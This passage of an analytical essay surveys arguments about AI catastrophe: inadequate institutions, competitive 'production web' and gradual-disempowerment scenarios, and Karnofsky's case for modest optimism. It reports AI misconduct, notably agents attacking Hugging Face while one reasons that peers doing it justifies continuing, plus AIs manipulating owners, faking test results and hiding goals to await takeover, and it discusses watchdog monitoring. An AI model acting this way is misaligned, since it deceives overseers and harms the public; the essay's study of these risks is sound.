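If a cautious policy has a 20 percent chance of producing a boom, a bold one needs more than a 60 percent chance to be better for the governor. A bold policy that doubled the country's chances to 40 percent would still be bad for the governor.

In 2013 Japan's new prime minister, Shinzo Abe, and new central bank governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, changed course and set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky wrote that the country's inflation-adjusted output, which had been falling, immediately grew by 2.3 percent. He took this as confirmation that he was right.

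Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures and found that Japan's output hadn't been falling, except during the global recession that began in 2008. It grew by about 2 percent in 2013, but he saw no clear change in the trend after Kuroda took over. He also had trouble seeing an effect on unemployment, the main subject of the article Yudkowsky had cited. The Bank of Japan didn't achieve lasting inflation at its 2 percent target until at least 2022. Barnett objected that Yudkowsky had repeatedly used the episode to show that he could know better than experts, and had got it wrong. He didn't conclude that creating more money was a mistake.

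Sumner replied that the new policy had raised Japan's output, but that "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive. Extra money can't raise output in the long run, he wrote, but there was good evidence that it had helped for a time. Share prices had jumped, unemployment had fallen to very low levels, and the working-age population was growing much more slowly than before, so just keeping output on its old trend was an achievement. He thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. Barnett roughly agreed.

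Another reader argued that Japan had never properly tried the policy Yudkowsky wanted, because creating enough money would have raised inflation, and inflation barely rose. If so, the data can't refute his original view, but he was wrong to call it confirmed. Barnett answered that a policy that didn't go far enough is different from one that nobody tested. If tight money had been costing Japan trillions, even a partial remedy should have had a noticeable effect. That seems logically right to me, though if the problem was smaller, the effect of a partial remedy could easily be hidden by everything else that affects an economy.

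The episode still supports a smaller claim, that Japan's policy was probably somewhat too tight and that the governors' incentives explain how such a mistake could last. Barnett accepts that his finding doesn't refute the book's central thesis. But the episode no longer shows that a well-read amateur can spot a trillion-dollar error. This matters for AI because many pessimists about institutions are also outsiders who think they can see what the people in charge can't.

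### What the theory forbids

These three causes are broad enough to explain almost any failure after it has happened. If a company ignores a danger, this could be explained by saying that its managers didn't bear the results, lacked credible information, or couldn't act alone. Yudkowsky warns that anyone who relaxes their self-doubt even slightly will find it "trivial" to argue that nearly anything is inadequate. He also counts ordinary cognitive bias as information that people can't pass on, which he calls a sleight of hand.

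The theory predicts that a cheap, well-known remedy won't go unused for years if one person could apply it alone, would gain by doing so, and could show others that it works. For example, a restaurant owner who could double the takings by unlocking the front door won't leave it locked for a decade. The theory also predicts that changing who bears the consequences of a decision will change behaviour, even when nobody has learned anything new.

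Two medical cases fit this second prediction fairly well. Infections from tubes in large veins once killed about 60,000 Americans a year, although a five-item checklist that included handwashing could at least halve the number of infections. Infections fell by 43 percent once hospitals began to adopt such precautions more widely, and a health-care law that tied hospitals' federal payments to reducing them was probably one reason. Deaths under anaesthesia stayed level for more than two decades despite extensive research. In the 1980s the profession adopted safety standards, and patients could more easily sue an anaesthetist who ignored them. The death rate eventually fell by more than 99 percent. Neither case is a clean test. For example, doctors had begun to think about anaesthetic accidents in a new way shortly before the standards came in, which may also have reduced deaths.

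One of Yudkowsky's footnotes contains a harder case, a finding that a fund holding only shares that are easy to sell short would have earned 5 percent more than ordinary index funds. This supports his claim that assets stay overpriced when nobody can bet against them. But it also seems to offer an easy way to beat index funds, and he says he doesn't know of any fund that follows the strategy. Perhaps the extra return wouldn't have lasted, or costs would have cancelled it out. If not, the strategy offered an easy profit that shouldn't exist in a market he considers the peak of human competence.

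One reader of the book pointed out that any civilization looks inadequate beside an imaginary one whose people are much cleverer. Yudkowsky's definition answers this objection if people use it. They have to state in advance which benefit they mean and what resources it would take, and then show that someone knew how to get it with those resources. Otherwise, they are saying little more than that the society is disappointing.

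Scott Aaronson, in his *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, calls the book's insights into failing bureaucracies "gold". Scott Alexander also admires its account of how bad systems persist, but he thinks Yudkowsky is too quick to dismiss the outside view, which means judging your own case by how often people in similar cases turn out to be right. Alexander's father used to come home from sales presentations convinced that he should buy a time-share. He couldn't refute the salesmen, but he never bought one because he knew that nearly everyone they persuaded regretted it. Yudkowsky says he hasn't seen people achieve great things through modesty, and Alexander replies that the purpose of modesty is to stop you from hurting yourself.

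Alexander's deeper objection is a regress. You may trust your own judgement over an institution's if it has bad incentives, but then you need to trust your judgement about those incentives. He compares Yudkowsky's advice to a book that tells readers to buy lots of shares because they're great at investing, sent in a package addressed only to Warren Buffett. The advice may suit the person it is meant for, but other people will think it is meant for them. An account of bad incentives shows that an institution could be making a mistake, but you need separate evidence to know that it is. In the dispute over Japan, Yudkowsky had a plausible account of the governors' incentives and still misread the growth figures.

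### The same causes in AI development

The people who decide how fast to build AI won't bear most of the harm if it goes wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $500 billion can earn $10 billion by releasing a system early, with a 1 percent chance of doing $5 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $50 billion, which far outweighs the gain. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its shareholders' expected loss is only 1 percent of $500 billion, or $5 billion, and they still profit on average from releasing early.

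Extinction fits this pattern less well, because the company's leaders would die too. They would still care more about their own lives than about those of several billion strangers, and some might accept a risk that the public wouldn't. But if they fully believed Yudkowsky's technical argument, and stopping would save them, self-interest alone would give them a strong reason to stop. Leaders who keep going may not believe the argument, in which case the failure is mostly one of information.

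Buyers of AI face something like the used-car problem. A customer can quickly see whether a system writes good code, but can't see whether it would behave well if it had a real chance to misbehave. A developer who accepts a high alignment tax therefore has trouble charging for it. Rivals can claim to be just as careful, and the careful developer has no convincing way to show the difference.

Unlike the seller of a used car, who knows whether it has a hidden fault, an AI developer may not know whether its own system is aligned. If the developer knows that it is, outside inspectors or liability rules could help it prove this to buyers. If nobody can tell, inspectors have nothing reliable to report, and the obstacle is technical. A test that could reliably detect misalignment would therefore weaken both grounds for pessimism, since it would help researchers find the fault and help honest developers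 show that they had fixed it.

Warnings about AI face the same difficulty. An expert who believes that AI will kill everyone has to compete with people who have warned of other disasters that never came. Officials who can't judge the technical argument may reasonably discount all such warnings, including a correct one. But it's much easier to get people to talk about AI than about the babies' nutrition.

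Finally, a developer that slows down alone may just hand the lead to a rival. Depending on what the developers believe, this is either more like the prisoner's dilemma or more like Craigslist, whose users would move to a better site if enough others did. If each developer expects to gain from being first and thinks the danger is modest, each will want to race even if all the others slow down, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation then needs inspections and penalties, because everyone is tempted to cheat.

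Suppose every developer is convinced that whoever builds superintelligence first will kill everyone. Each would then want to stop if the others did, but stopping alone would save nobody. As with Craigslist, there are two stable outcomes, one where everyone stops and one where everyone continues, and the developers' main problem is trusting that the others will stop too. More convincing evidence of technical hardness should therefore make coordination easier. Formal models of AI races include the size of the danger and the developers' knowledge of it as variables for much the same reason.

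Developers disagree about the danger, so an agreement would probably have to bind some who would prefer to race. Yudkowsky and Soares plan for this. According to Transformer's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they want an international authority to monitor every cluster larger than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, a ban on publishing research into more powerful AI techniques, and treaties backed by the threat of bombing data centres. The reviewer understands why people with their beliefs would want such measures, but says they don't adequately explain why these are the right ones or why others would fall short.

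The theory of inadequate equilibria explains why no company would adopt such limits alone, but it doesn't show that only limits this severe would work. In the medical cases, people made progress with much smaller changes, such as a payment rule, a professional standard and an approval for one product. Those changes came after years of avoidable deaths, and doctors could count the deaths and try again. Whether similar changes would be enough for AI depends partly on whether developers would get the same chance to learn from their failures, which is the issue in Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try.

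## The view that catastrophe comes from competition and structural failure

Bad incentives can lead a company to release an AI it doesn't control. Some researchers think people could lose control of the future even if every AI did roughly what its owner asked, because competition would force each owner to keep up with the others. This would be a structural failure, meaning harm that comes from the incentives among many actors rather than from one system's defect or one person's malice. A traffic jam is a mild example, since the drivers are stuck even though all the cars work and everyone wants to get home.

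If this view is right, humanity could completely solve the technical problem of alignment and still face disaster. Critics reply that its disaster scenarios require misaligned AI.

### The Production Web

The best-known story of this kind comes from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), an essay by Andrew Critch, then an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. The story begins with software companies selling an AI "management assistant" that studies a firm's cash flow, work and internal relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff and settle quarrels. Firms that rely on it heavily outperform their rivals, so others follow, and soon it is replacing managers and some chief executives.

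In Critch's scenario, the most automated firms increasingly trade with each other because they can close deals faster than firms that wait for people. Builders, utilities and raw-material suppliers link up with robotic factories that can make almost anything, until the network, which Critch calls the production web, can run without outside help. One member develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous payoffs.

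At first people benefit because goods become extremely cheap. But regulators can't work out how the companies produce so much, partly because the companies have switched to digital currencies that leave no paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them happy. Lawsuits fail because competition law requires evidence that consumers are worse off, and consumers seem to be doing very well. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the factories too much to shut them down. The factories gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

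Critch then retells the story with some of the roles changed, and people die out in every version. In one version, the software replaces engineers first and managers later. In another, the banks automate and keep the companies' business, and governments demand regular reports on how the companies' plans will benefit society. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to relax theirs or lose influence. In a faster version, which takes little more than a year, automated organisations give people houses, cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation, and then start covering the planet with factories.

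Critch uses these stories to introduce the robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to continue whichever actor carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front and the back can swap places and the group will still reach the restaurant. Critch adds that persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one person to stay behind. Similarly, aligning or shutting down a single AI company might not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all AI companies compete.

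In the Production Web, competition keeps the process going. A firm that retains its human managers loses business to firms that don't, and then either copies them or shrinks. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop. A thermostat works the same way. If you open a window, it turns on the heating and brings the room back to its old temperature. Critch doesn't see competition as an agent with a plan, and he says that some processes of this kind protect society.

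We could explain the disaster by listing what each company did or by pointing to the competitive pressure on all of them. Critch thinks both explanations can be true, just as chemistry and biology can both describe a human body, but they lead to different remedies. The first leads to giving every AI a strong preference against human extinction, and the second to making competition less intense. Critch thinks we arguably need both.

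Critch counts Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* as earlier work on the same subject. But the soybean-oil case stayed equally bad for years, whereas the Production Web keeps getting worse because each round of automation raises the speed that everyone else has to match.

The stories depend on firms reliably adopting whatever is most efficient. As one reader objected, big firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against the changes. Critch also tells several versions, but being able to imagine several routes to the same end isn't much evidence that the end is likely.

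### Getting what you can measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways AI could end in catastrophe. The first, which resembles the Production Web, depends on the difference between goals that are easy to measure over a short time and goals that aren't. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him decide whether electing her would lead to the kind of society he wants. Similarly, it's easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase somebody's wealth on paper than their real control over resources.

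Machine learning makes measurable goals even easier to achieve, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score well. A police force might use it to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. In time, the AI does this by hiding the force's failures and intimidating people who might complain. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when they try to use the money, their AI advisers manipulate them into thinking they've had an effect.

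People notice some of these problems and improve the measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated to fix by reasoning about it, so they use machine learning for the repairs as well, and it too optimizes for something measurable. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a while, and the AI's behavior looks a lot like ordinary corporate lobbying. Some states may try to slow down, but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

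In Christiano's scenario, as in Critch's stories, nobody stages a coup and competition punishes anyone who slows down. But Christiano presents this as one of the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", which means getting an AI to try to do what its user wants. The police wanted less crime and got an AI that reduced complaints instead, so the AI is misaligned even if it never forms a secret plan. Christiano therefore sees a technical failure that competition makes worse, while Critch thinks the failure lies in competition itself and that good technical work on each AI wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

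In *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours warns that people could lose power or die out even if developers stop AI systems from seeking power and scheming against us. Christiano could agree, because his police AI doesn't scheme. A bolder claim is that people could lose control even when every AI is aligned.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, try to explain why companies and governments would stop serving people. They begin by noting that economies, cultures and states mostly give people things they want, though nothing guarantees this. People influence these institutions partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy. They also have influence because the institutions can't function without human labour and thought, and so have to keep people alive, educated and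 fairly cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues call this second kind of influence implicit, and it's easy to overlook because no society has ever had to do without it.

Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. If AI can do the work for less, a smaller share of income goes to wages, and companies can do more of their business with each other. People can still refuse to buy a product, but a boycott puts little pressure on companies when the people boycotting have hardly any money.

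Culture has also depended on people, because stories and beliefs have always needed human minds to spread. An idea that ruins everyone who believes it will probably run out of believers. This protection has never been very reliable, since many destructive ideas have spread widely, but it would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of what people read.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who treats people badly enough may lose tax revenue or find that the army won't fire on a crowd. If a government can tax AI companies instead and automate its police, it has less to fear from its citizens. Some oil-rich states are a partial precedent, because a government that lives on oil money needs its people's taxes less and often gives them less say. Norway shows that this doesn't have to happen, although it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

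The three areas also affect one another. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and media campaigns, which produce laws that favour more automation. AI would also be better than people at exploiting incentives that are already harmful. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose the ability to command resources, influence decisions and perhaps even feed themselves. Managers and ministers could bring this about by each replacing some staff for sensible reasons, without any AI needing to seize power.

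Institutions plausibly treat people they need better. But rich democracies also look after millions of pensioners, who do little paid work. Pensioners vote, which suggests that deliberate control can protect people whose labour nobody needs. However, the workers who pay for pensions expect to draw them one day, and the owners of an automated economy would have no such reason to be generous. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether votes and laws would keep their force once the people behind them had no economic or military importance. No country has been in this situation, so there is little direct evidence.

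### Would aligned AI warn its owners?

Several readers of Critch's essay, including the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, objected that the AI systems in the Production Web stories weren't aligned with their own users or owners. Christiano agreed and asked how the shareholders could end up with nothing if the companies' AI was really working for them. He accepted that competition would make companies produce and save a great deal, but argued that this doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. In his view, an aligned AI chief executive would return the shareholders' resources when they asked and explain to the board where things were heading. If oxygen were running out, it would try as hard to secure oxygen as it did to secure electricity for the factories.

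Christiano also thought companies would gain very little by neglecting people. He imagined a world where the average person saves 99 percent of their income and invests it, while one investor saves only 95 percent. She can spend five times as large a share of her income as the others do. By the time the economy has grown 10,000 times larger, he estimated, her share of it will have fallen by about half. If each fortune grows in proportion to the fraction its owner saves, the part of her original share that remains is

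10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

so she loses slightly less than a third, which makes his point even stronger. Keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a tiny part of such an economy. But the calculation assumes that she keeps her property, and he acknowledged that war or theft could take far more from her than slow growth would.

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, added that governments would have aligned advisers too. If a race between companies was about to kill everyone, the advisers would tell the leaders of the major powers, who would die along with everyone else. These governments already regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, for much less serious reasons. There are few enough of them to negotiate, and they could give up a lot and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman allowed that this might change if AI let tiny countries or firms match the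 major powers. He also thought it possible, but unlikely, that the United States and China would knowingly take enormous risks despite good advice.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagined a board that meets regularly with its AI chief executive to check that the AI is still doing what the board wants. The meetings make the company slower than its rivals, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting first. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board insists. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree to do so. The company drifts away from what anyone wanted even though the AI has obeyed every instruction.

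He also warned against treating a number very close to 1 as if it were exactly 1. An AI that gets each decision right with probability 0.9999 will almost certainly make mistakes over a million decisions, about a hundred on average. The warning is fair, but the mistakes will be fatal only if they add up or if one is too serious to correct.

Christiano thought this AI was simply misaligned. He said that standard examples of what alignment research is trying to prevent include an assistant that keeps you happy with each decision while moving further from what you really want, and one that behaves well only when you can check.

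Critch then described a different case, in which some people in a country that wants to preserve human values come to care only about efficiency and power. Their AI is aligned with them and makes the country more productive, so a rival country lets a similar group grow. These groups gradually take over both countries, and later lose control themselves. Christiano asked why people who care only about power should do better than people who care about human welfare and also invest for the future. Critch suggested that production is a simple goal, so people and companies that pursue it can cooperate more easily than those with complicated values. Christiano didn't see how competition would favour such cooperation, since an American manufacturer that freely shared its best methods with Chinese rivals would lose out to one that charged for them.

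Another reader suggested a war that starts even though nobody has a badly misaligned AI. In Critch's version, two countries set up systems to detect and answer an attack, and a false alarm leads to a war that kills everyone. The reader added AI advisers who are loyal but bad at bargaining, and who sincerely persuade their governments to make threats that take effect automatically and go wrong. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand over such decisions completely to systems that couldn't predict the danger. The reader was less sure, because leaders might see an AI do well at many other things and assume it was good at this too. The example with the advisers seems to me the better counterexample, since a loyal AI can still have bad judgement, though it requires the AI to be surprisingly bad at one important task.

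Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay in his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought the story needed failures of both alignment and coordination, and that it would no longer be very plausible if people fixed either one. Critch agreed. Critch and Christiano also came close to agreeing that better alignment and better cooperation would both help, but they still differed over which deserved more effort. Critch saw at least a 10 percent chance this century that competing societies would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, and at most about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single power.

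The remaining disagreement was largely about how much of a competitive disadvantage alignment would create. If a few people can check an AI's direction in a couple of days, an aligned company will hardly fall behind by doing so. Critch expects that even modest delays could make a company fall too far behind when rivals make decisions in seconds. Christiano thinks the disadvantage comes mainly from the difficulty of aligning each AI, so technical progress would reduce it. Nobody could measure this disadvantage in 2021, and it will depend on how much faster than people the AI systems are and how well people can understand them.

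Christiano's objection seems strong when the victims own the AIs, because an aligned AI would warn its owner. It is weaker when the victims are other people. A dictator's aligned AI adviser might tell him, correctly, that he no longer needs his taxpayers or his army. Critch's essay also cites Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts and describes a businessman called Bob who knowingly accepts a deal in which he gets a great business and the AI gets the future. Bob's AI doesn't have to deceive him, because he doesn't care much about what he is giving away. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is harder to answer than the Production Web because it holds even if every AI is loyal to its owner, provided that most people don't own an AI that matters.

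### Solving alignment and surviving

People who say that alignment won't save us often mean either that nobody can solve it or that solving it wouldn't be enough. Neither claim implies the other. Alignment might be easy to solve but not enough to prevent catastrophe, or it might be impossible to solve even though a solution would have been enough.

Seth Herd assumes in his 2024 essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that alignment is solved, and he expects developers to use the solution to build AI that obeys whoever controls it. If several groups have such an AI and each can secretly make its own more capable, the first to attack will probably win, so even a peaceful group has reason to fear waiting. The first group to build one could try to stop everyone else from doing so, but that would be risky and perhaps violent. Herd doesn't consider disaster inevitable. Nuclear deterrence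 works because the victim can strike back, and a surprise attack by a much more capable AI might leave nobody able to, so Shulman's comparison with nuclear weapons offers only some comfort.

In *ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen questions whether alignment is the right goal for work on artificial superintelligence (ASI). He worries less about an AI escaping control than about the power that comes from understanding the world deeply. If an AI with that understanding discovers a cheap way to make a devastating weapon, the discovery is dangerous even if the AI is perfectly obedient. Alignment work also makes AI more useful and easier to sell, so it may speed up AI development. Christiano's objection doesn't help much here, since an AI loyal to a terrorist would have no reason to warn anyone else.

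In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argues that researchers won't one day solve safety and then be able to relax. On this view, safety is more like food hygiene, where inspectors keep visiting kitchens, including those that passed last time, because nobody expects to solve food poisoning for good. The technical problems aren't necessarily hopeless, but someone has to keep applying the solutions and prevent powerful people from misusing them.

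Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, makes both claims and adds that alignment isn't well defined. People disagree about values and change their minds, and AI may influence what they come to want. He also warns against calling an AI misaligned just because something bad happened later. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, exactly as its users wished. If transformers eventually do great harm, that wouldn't show that the AI had been misaligned. Critch had similarly asked Kosoy whether she was judging the Production Web's AI by its decisions or only by how the story ended. Christiano at least partly answers this question, because he can point to conduct that is wrong at the time, such as refusing to return an owner's property.

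Großmann uses "not solvable" to mean that no general method can guarantee an AI's alignment in every situation it may meet. Computer scientists have proved that checking even simple properties of some neural networks can take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case, and that no procedure can always give an answer for sufficiently general programs. Monitors can miss things, training reinforces imperfect substitutes for what people want, and rare failures add up, as Critch also warned.

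He accepts that these worst-case results don't rule out success with narrower systems, and that many uses don't need perfection, which makes his claim much weaker than the title suggests. Programmers can't check every possible program either, but they write many reliable ones. Even Yudkowsky's standard for success is far below perfection, so a proof that perfect guarantees are impossible doesn't show that developers can't meet his standard.

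Großmann's argument that alignment isn't sufficient is more persuasive. In one example, police observe more crime in an area because they sent more officers there, so a prediction system recommends sending still more. This feedback can keep escalating even if the officers record crime accurately wherever they go. In another, a small group of hackers encounters unfamiliar software and would normally give up. An aligned AI makes the attack possible by explaining how the software is built, interpreting some logs and adapting some old code, each of which is reasonable to help with.

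Großmann also cites experiments in which groups of AI agents behaved worse than individual ones. Shen and colleagues built organisations out of models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic uses for Claude. The organisations were better than single agents at reaching business goals but worse at keeping to the principles. De Marzo and colleagues found that pressure to conform could lead a population of agents to adopt the opposite of the position each would take by default. But, as Großmann concedes, none of this work established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so Christiano could reply that better-aligned agents would have done better together.

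The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is just as hard to classify. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called it a misalignment incident. Großmann quotes an agent that recognised the attack was outside its intended task but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent knew its developers didn't intend this, so it was misaligned in the ordinary sense. But it cited the other agents' behaviour as a reason, and testing that agent alone might not have revealed this.

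Großmann criticises MIRI for demanding a halt to AI development until someone solves alignment, because he thinks that may never happen and that waiting could delay other protections. He wants institutions to monitor AI's effects continuously and become more resilient. Kulveit and colleagues' argument poses a problem for this plan, because the institutions that would have to protect people may need them less and less. It would therefore be safer to strengthen these institutions while they still depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

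## The view that modest competence would be enough

Most of the pessimists described so far assume that catastrophe will follow unless people do something unusually well. Holden Karnofsky disputes this. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and now advises Anthropic on preparing for advanced AI. He rates humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10, yet thinks things will probably turn out well.

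In his 2023 essay *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky imagines humanity surviving despite putting up a terrible fight. The title plays on Yudkowsky's phrase "death with dignity", which describes a doomed humanity that at least fights well. Even if the field working on AI takeover risk stops growing, gains no influence and makes no surprising discoveries, Karnofsky puts the chance of avoiding takeover above 10 percent.

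He thinks the burden of proof is on the pessimists, because takeover is one specific event and a poor response doesn't make it certain. One reader found this a weak default because inventors have rarely shown much foresight, citing social media and the food industry. If people have never really steered technology, he argued, a good future would take a big improvement. That may be true of a good future, but social media and junk food did their damage without killing everyone, so they are better evidence that AI will cause harm than that it will cause extinction.

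### Why human-level AI might be manageable

Karnofsky divides the problem into two stages. Developers first have to get useful work out of AI with roughly human-level abilities. Then somebody has to prevent a catastrophe as AI becomes far more capable.

In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky distinguishes AI that is merely misaligned from AI that is misaligned and seeks power. An AI might care more about fun and less about health than its developers intended, without wanting to run the world. Plenty of people would like to take over the world, he says, but since they can't, most of them follow the rules and try to enjoy life. Employers still get useful work from them.

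Whether an AI seeks power may depend on its training. Karnofsky used to assume that developers would have to reward AI for long, open-ended projects, such as making money by any means. Such training could teach an AI to deceive people and gather resources. By 2025 he thought developers had got further than he expected by rewarding short tasks with results that are easy to check, mostly in programming. A model trained this way may learn to fake a passing result, but some software engineers do that too, and few of them try to seize power.

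Hubinger agrees about which kind of training is most dangerous. In early 2024, according to his *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he gave long-horizon training a 20 to 25 percent chance of being a catastrophic problem. He gave the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text, only 5 to 10 percent, and has since lowered that to between 1 and 5 percent. But he thinks developers are clearly moving towards training on longer tasks, because an AI that can run a business would be worth a great deal. Karnofsky's first stage is therefore safer if AI learns to do research before developers start training it to run companies. Hubinger concludes, oddly, that in this one respect, reaching human-level AI sooner makes it less likely to seek power.

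Karnofsky would also take some fairly simple precautions. *Success without dignity* suggests training AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AIs are dangerous, while people check a random sample of the arguments in depth. Developers could also search hard for situations that make an AI misbehave, and train it using what they can read of its internal states. Karnofsky imagines being an AI that wants to take over while three other AIs watch him and somebody probes his brain with some success, and he thinks he would feel fairly hopeless. A sufficiently superhuman AI could defeat all these precautions, but he expects people to get a lot of useful work done before one exists.

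The other AIs might not object, though. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, one of them treated its peers' participation as a reason to continue. This suggests that adding more AIs won't automatically restrain any of them, although the attack didn't test Karnofsky's proposal, because those agents weren't trained to find fault with each other.

Karnofsky also accepts the pessimists' point that an AI with bad goals might do best by hiding them and waiting. In his version, it waits until people have put it in charge of nearly everything. He says this leaves researchers in "an almost impossible position". His partial answer is to put such an AI under time pressure, since it may lose its chance if it waits too long while alignment research keeps advancing.

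### What a few months could achieve

If the first stage goes well, Karnofsky thinks that even a few months of it could produce thousands or millions of person-years of work. To take invented numbers, half a million copies of an AI, each working ten times as fast as a person for three months, would do

500,000 × 10 × 0.25 = 1.25 million person-years

of work. Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, in which AI agents beat human proposals for reducing alignment failures, are an early sign that some of this work is possible.

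The AIs could also spend some of that time on work other than alignment. They might document the dangers so thoroughly that governments act, invent ways for rivals to verify that nobody is building unsafe AI, or write something like antivirus software to detect and stop dangerous AI. Karnofsky argues that safety research wouldn't have to keep up with other AI research for long, because a single cheap alignment method that works on much smarter systems, or a single decisive demonstration of danger, could be enough. *Why AI risk might be solved*, an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, describes a similar hope that AI ten times as intelligent as humans would probably still use concepts humans can understand, so humans could oversee it and leave it to handle much stronger systems.

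*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) doubts that there will be a separate period for this work. AI's abilities develop unevenly, so by the time it can do expert research without help, companies may already have deployed powerful agents on a large scale. The essay also expects safety to come from several imperfect defences, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, rather than from one brilliant solution found by an AI scientist. Karnofsky can accept this, since a huge AI workforce would be well suited to building such defences. The timing is a more serious problem, because the safety work he has in mind may have to happen while less careful companies are already using equally capable AI for other things.

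Hubinger thinks handing alignment research to AI is a very good plan, but he wants people to keep working on the hard problems. They have to align the AI researcher first, which may require some of the solutions they want from it. If they have never worked on the hard problems, they won't know what to ask it for or be able to judge its progress. A race may also leave too little time for the AI to finish the work.

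The same AIs could also speed up the development of more dangerous ones. It would help if their research mostly let developers run more AIs of about human ability, because developers would already know how to manage those. Karnofsky thinks the research is more likely to make each AI smarter. On his view, then, institutions still have to put a good share of these AIs to work on safety, even though other uses would make more money.

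### Good odds and too much risk

80,000 Hours summarises Karnofsky's position as roughly even odds of a good outcome if humanity stays reckless. In the conversation, he says only that we'll "probably get a happy ending", and calls this a subjective guess. He compares AI to COVID, where he thinks governments handled most things badly but vaccines arrived quickly, and to climate change, where cheap solar power may rescue a world that has responded terribly. His essay makes the same point by noting that a person under a mosquito net full of holes won't necessarily get malaria.

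In 2023 he listed three main objections to his optimism. AI might go far beyond human ability before anyone has safe human-level AI to help. It might be very hard to build even human-level AI without giving it ambitious goals of its own. Or a few misaligned AIs might be able to destroy a world that contained many more aligned ones. He thought each objection was less than 50 percent likely to be right, but that leaves a lot of room for at least one of them to be. If each had a 40 percent chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be

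1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78

Even if each of three independent objections had only a 20 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 0.49. This calculation is too simple, because the objections may not be independent, and one could be right without everyone dying. But finding every argument for doom unconvincing isn't enough to conclude that doom is unlikely.

Karnofsky answers the third objection with an appeal to history. Police must obey rules that criminals ignore, yet most places still have law and order because the police have more resources. He expects the same if careful companies run most of the world's AI. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, worried that the most reckless company might also have the best model, or that somebody might use a badly guarded AI to make a biological weapon. Karnofsky agrees that it would be a problem if the reckless companies were ahead.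 The comparison with policing also works less well for biological weapons, because a small group might do enormous damage before the better-equipped side could respond.

Even so, he says society is taking far more risk with AI than with anything else, and that if everyone thought as he does, we would probably pause AI development until developers could make a strong case for safety. He sees no way to make the risk low without government rules that bind every company. Other relatively hopeful researchers also give alarming estimates. Transformer reports that Dalrymple, for example, finds current models more aligned than he expected, but the low end of his range for existential risk is still 5 percent.

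Karnofsky's odds also affect what he thinks is worth doing. He believes some pessimists picture the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that stays near zero until people have done an enormous amount of work. On the standard logistic curve, the benefit of a small improvement is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current chance of success, so it is about 25 times as large at 50 percent as at 1 percent. Someone who thinks we have even odds therefore has good reason to value the cheap safety measures Karnofsky favours, while someone who thinks we are near the bottom of the curve may see them as a distraction.

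### Developers who don't want to slow down

Karnofsky says the prisoner's dilemma explains "almost nothing" about the problem, though people worried about AI often use it to describe the race. In their account, every developer would like to slow down but can't trust the others to do the same. Karnofsky thinks many developers would keep racing even if everyone else offered to stop, because they don't believe in the danger or don't care about it. If Anthropic dropped out, he thinks, its rivals would be delighted to have a better chance of winning and hiring. He compares racing against such developers to fighting off tigers in the wilderness, which doesn't betray anyone in a prisoner's dilemma.

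A simple example shows how much depends on beliefs. Suppose two evenly matched companies are racing for a prize worth $1 trillion, and slowing down together would reduce it to $900 billion. Each company's expected winnings would fall from $500 billion to $450 billion. If its leaders count a catastrophe as a $10 trillion loss, they will want the joint slowdown only if they think it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

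$50 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.5 percentage points

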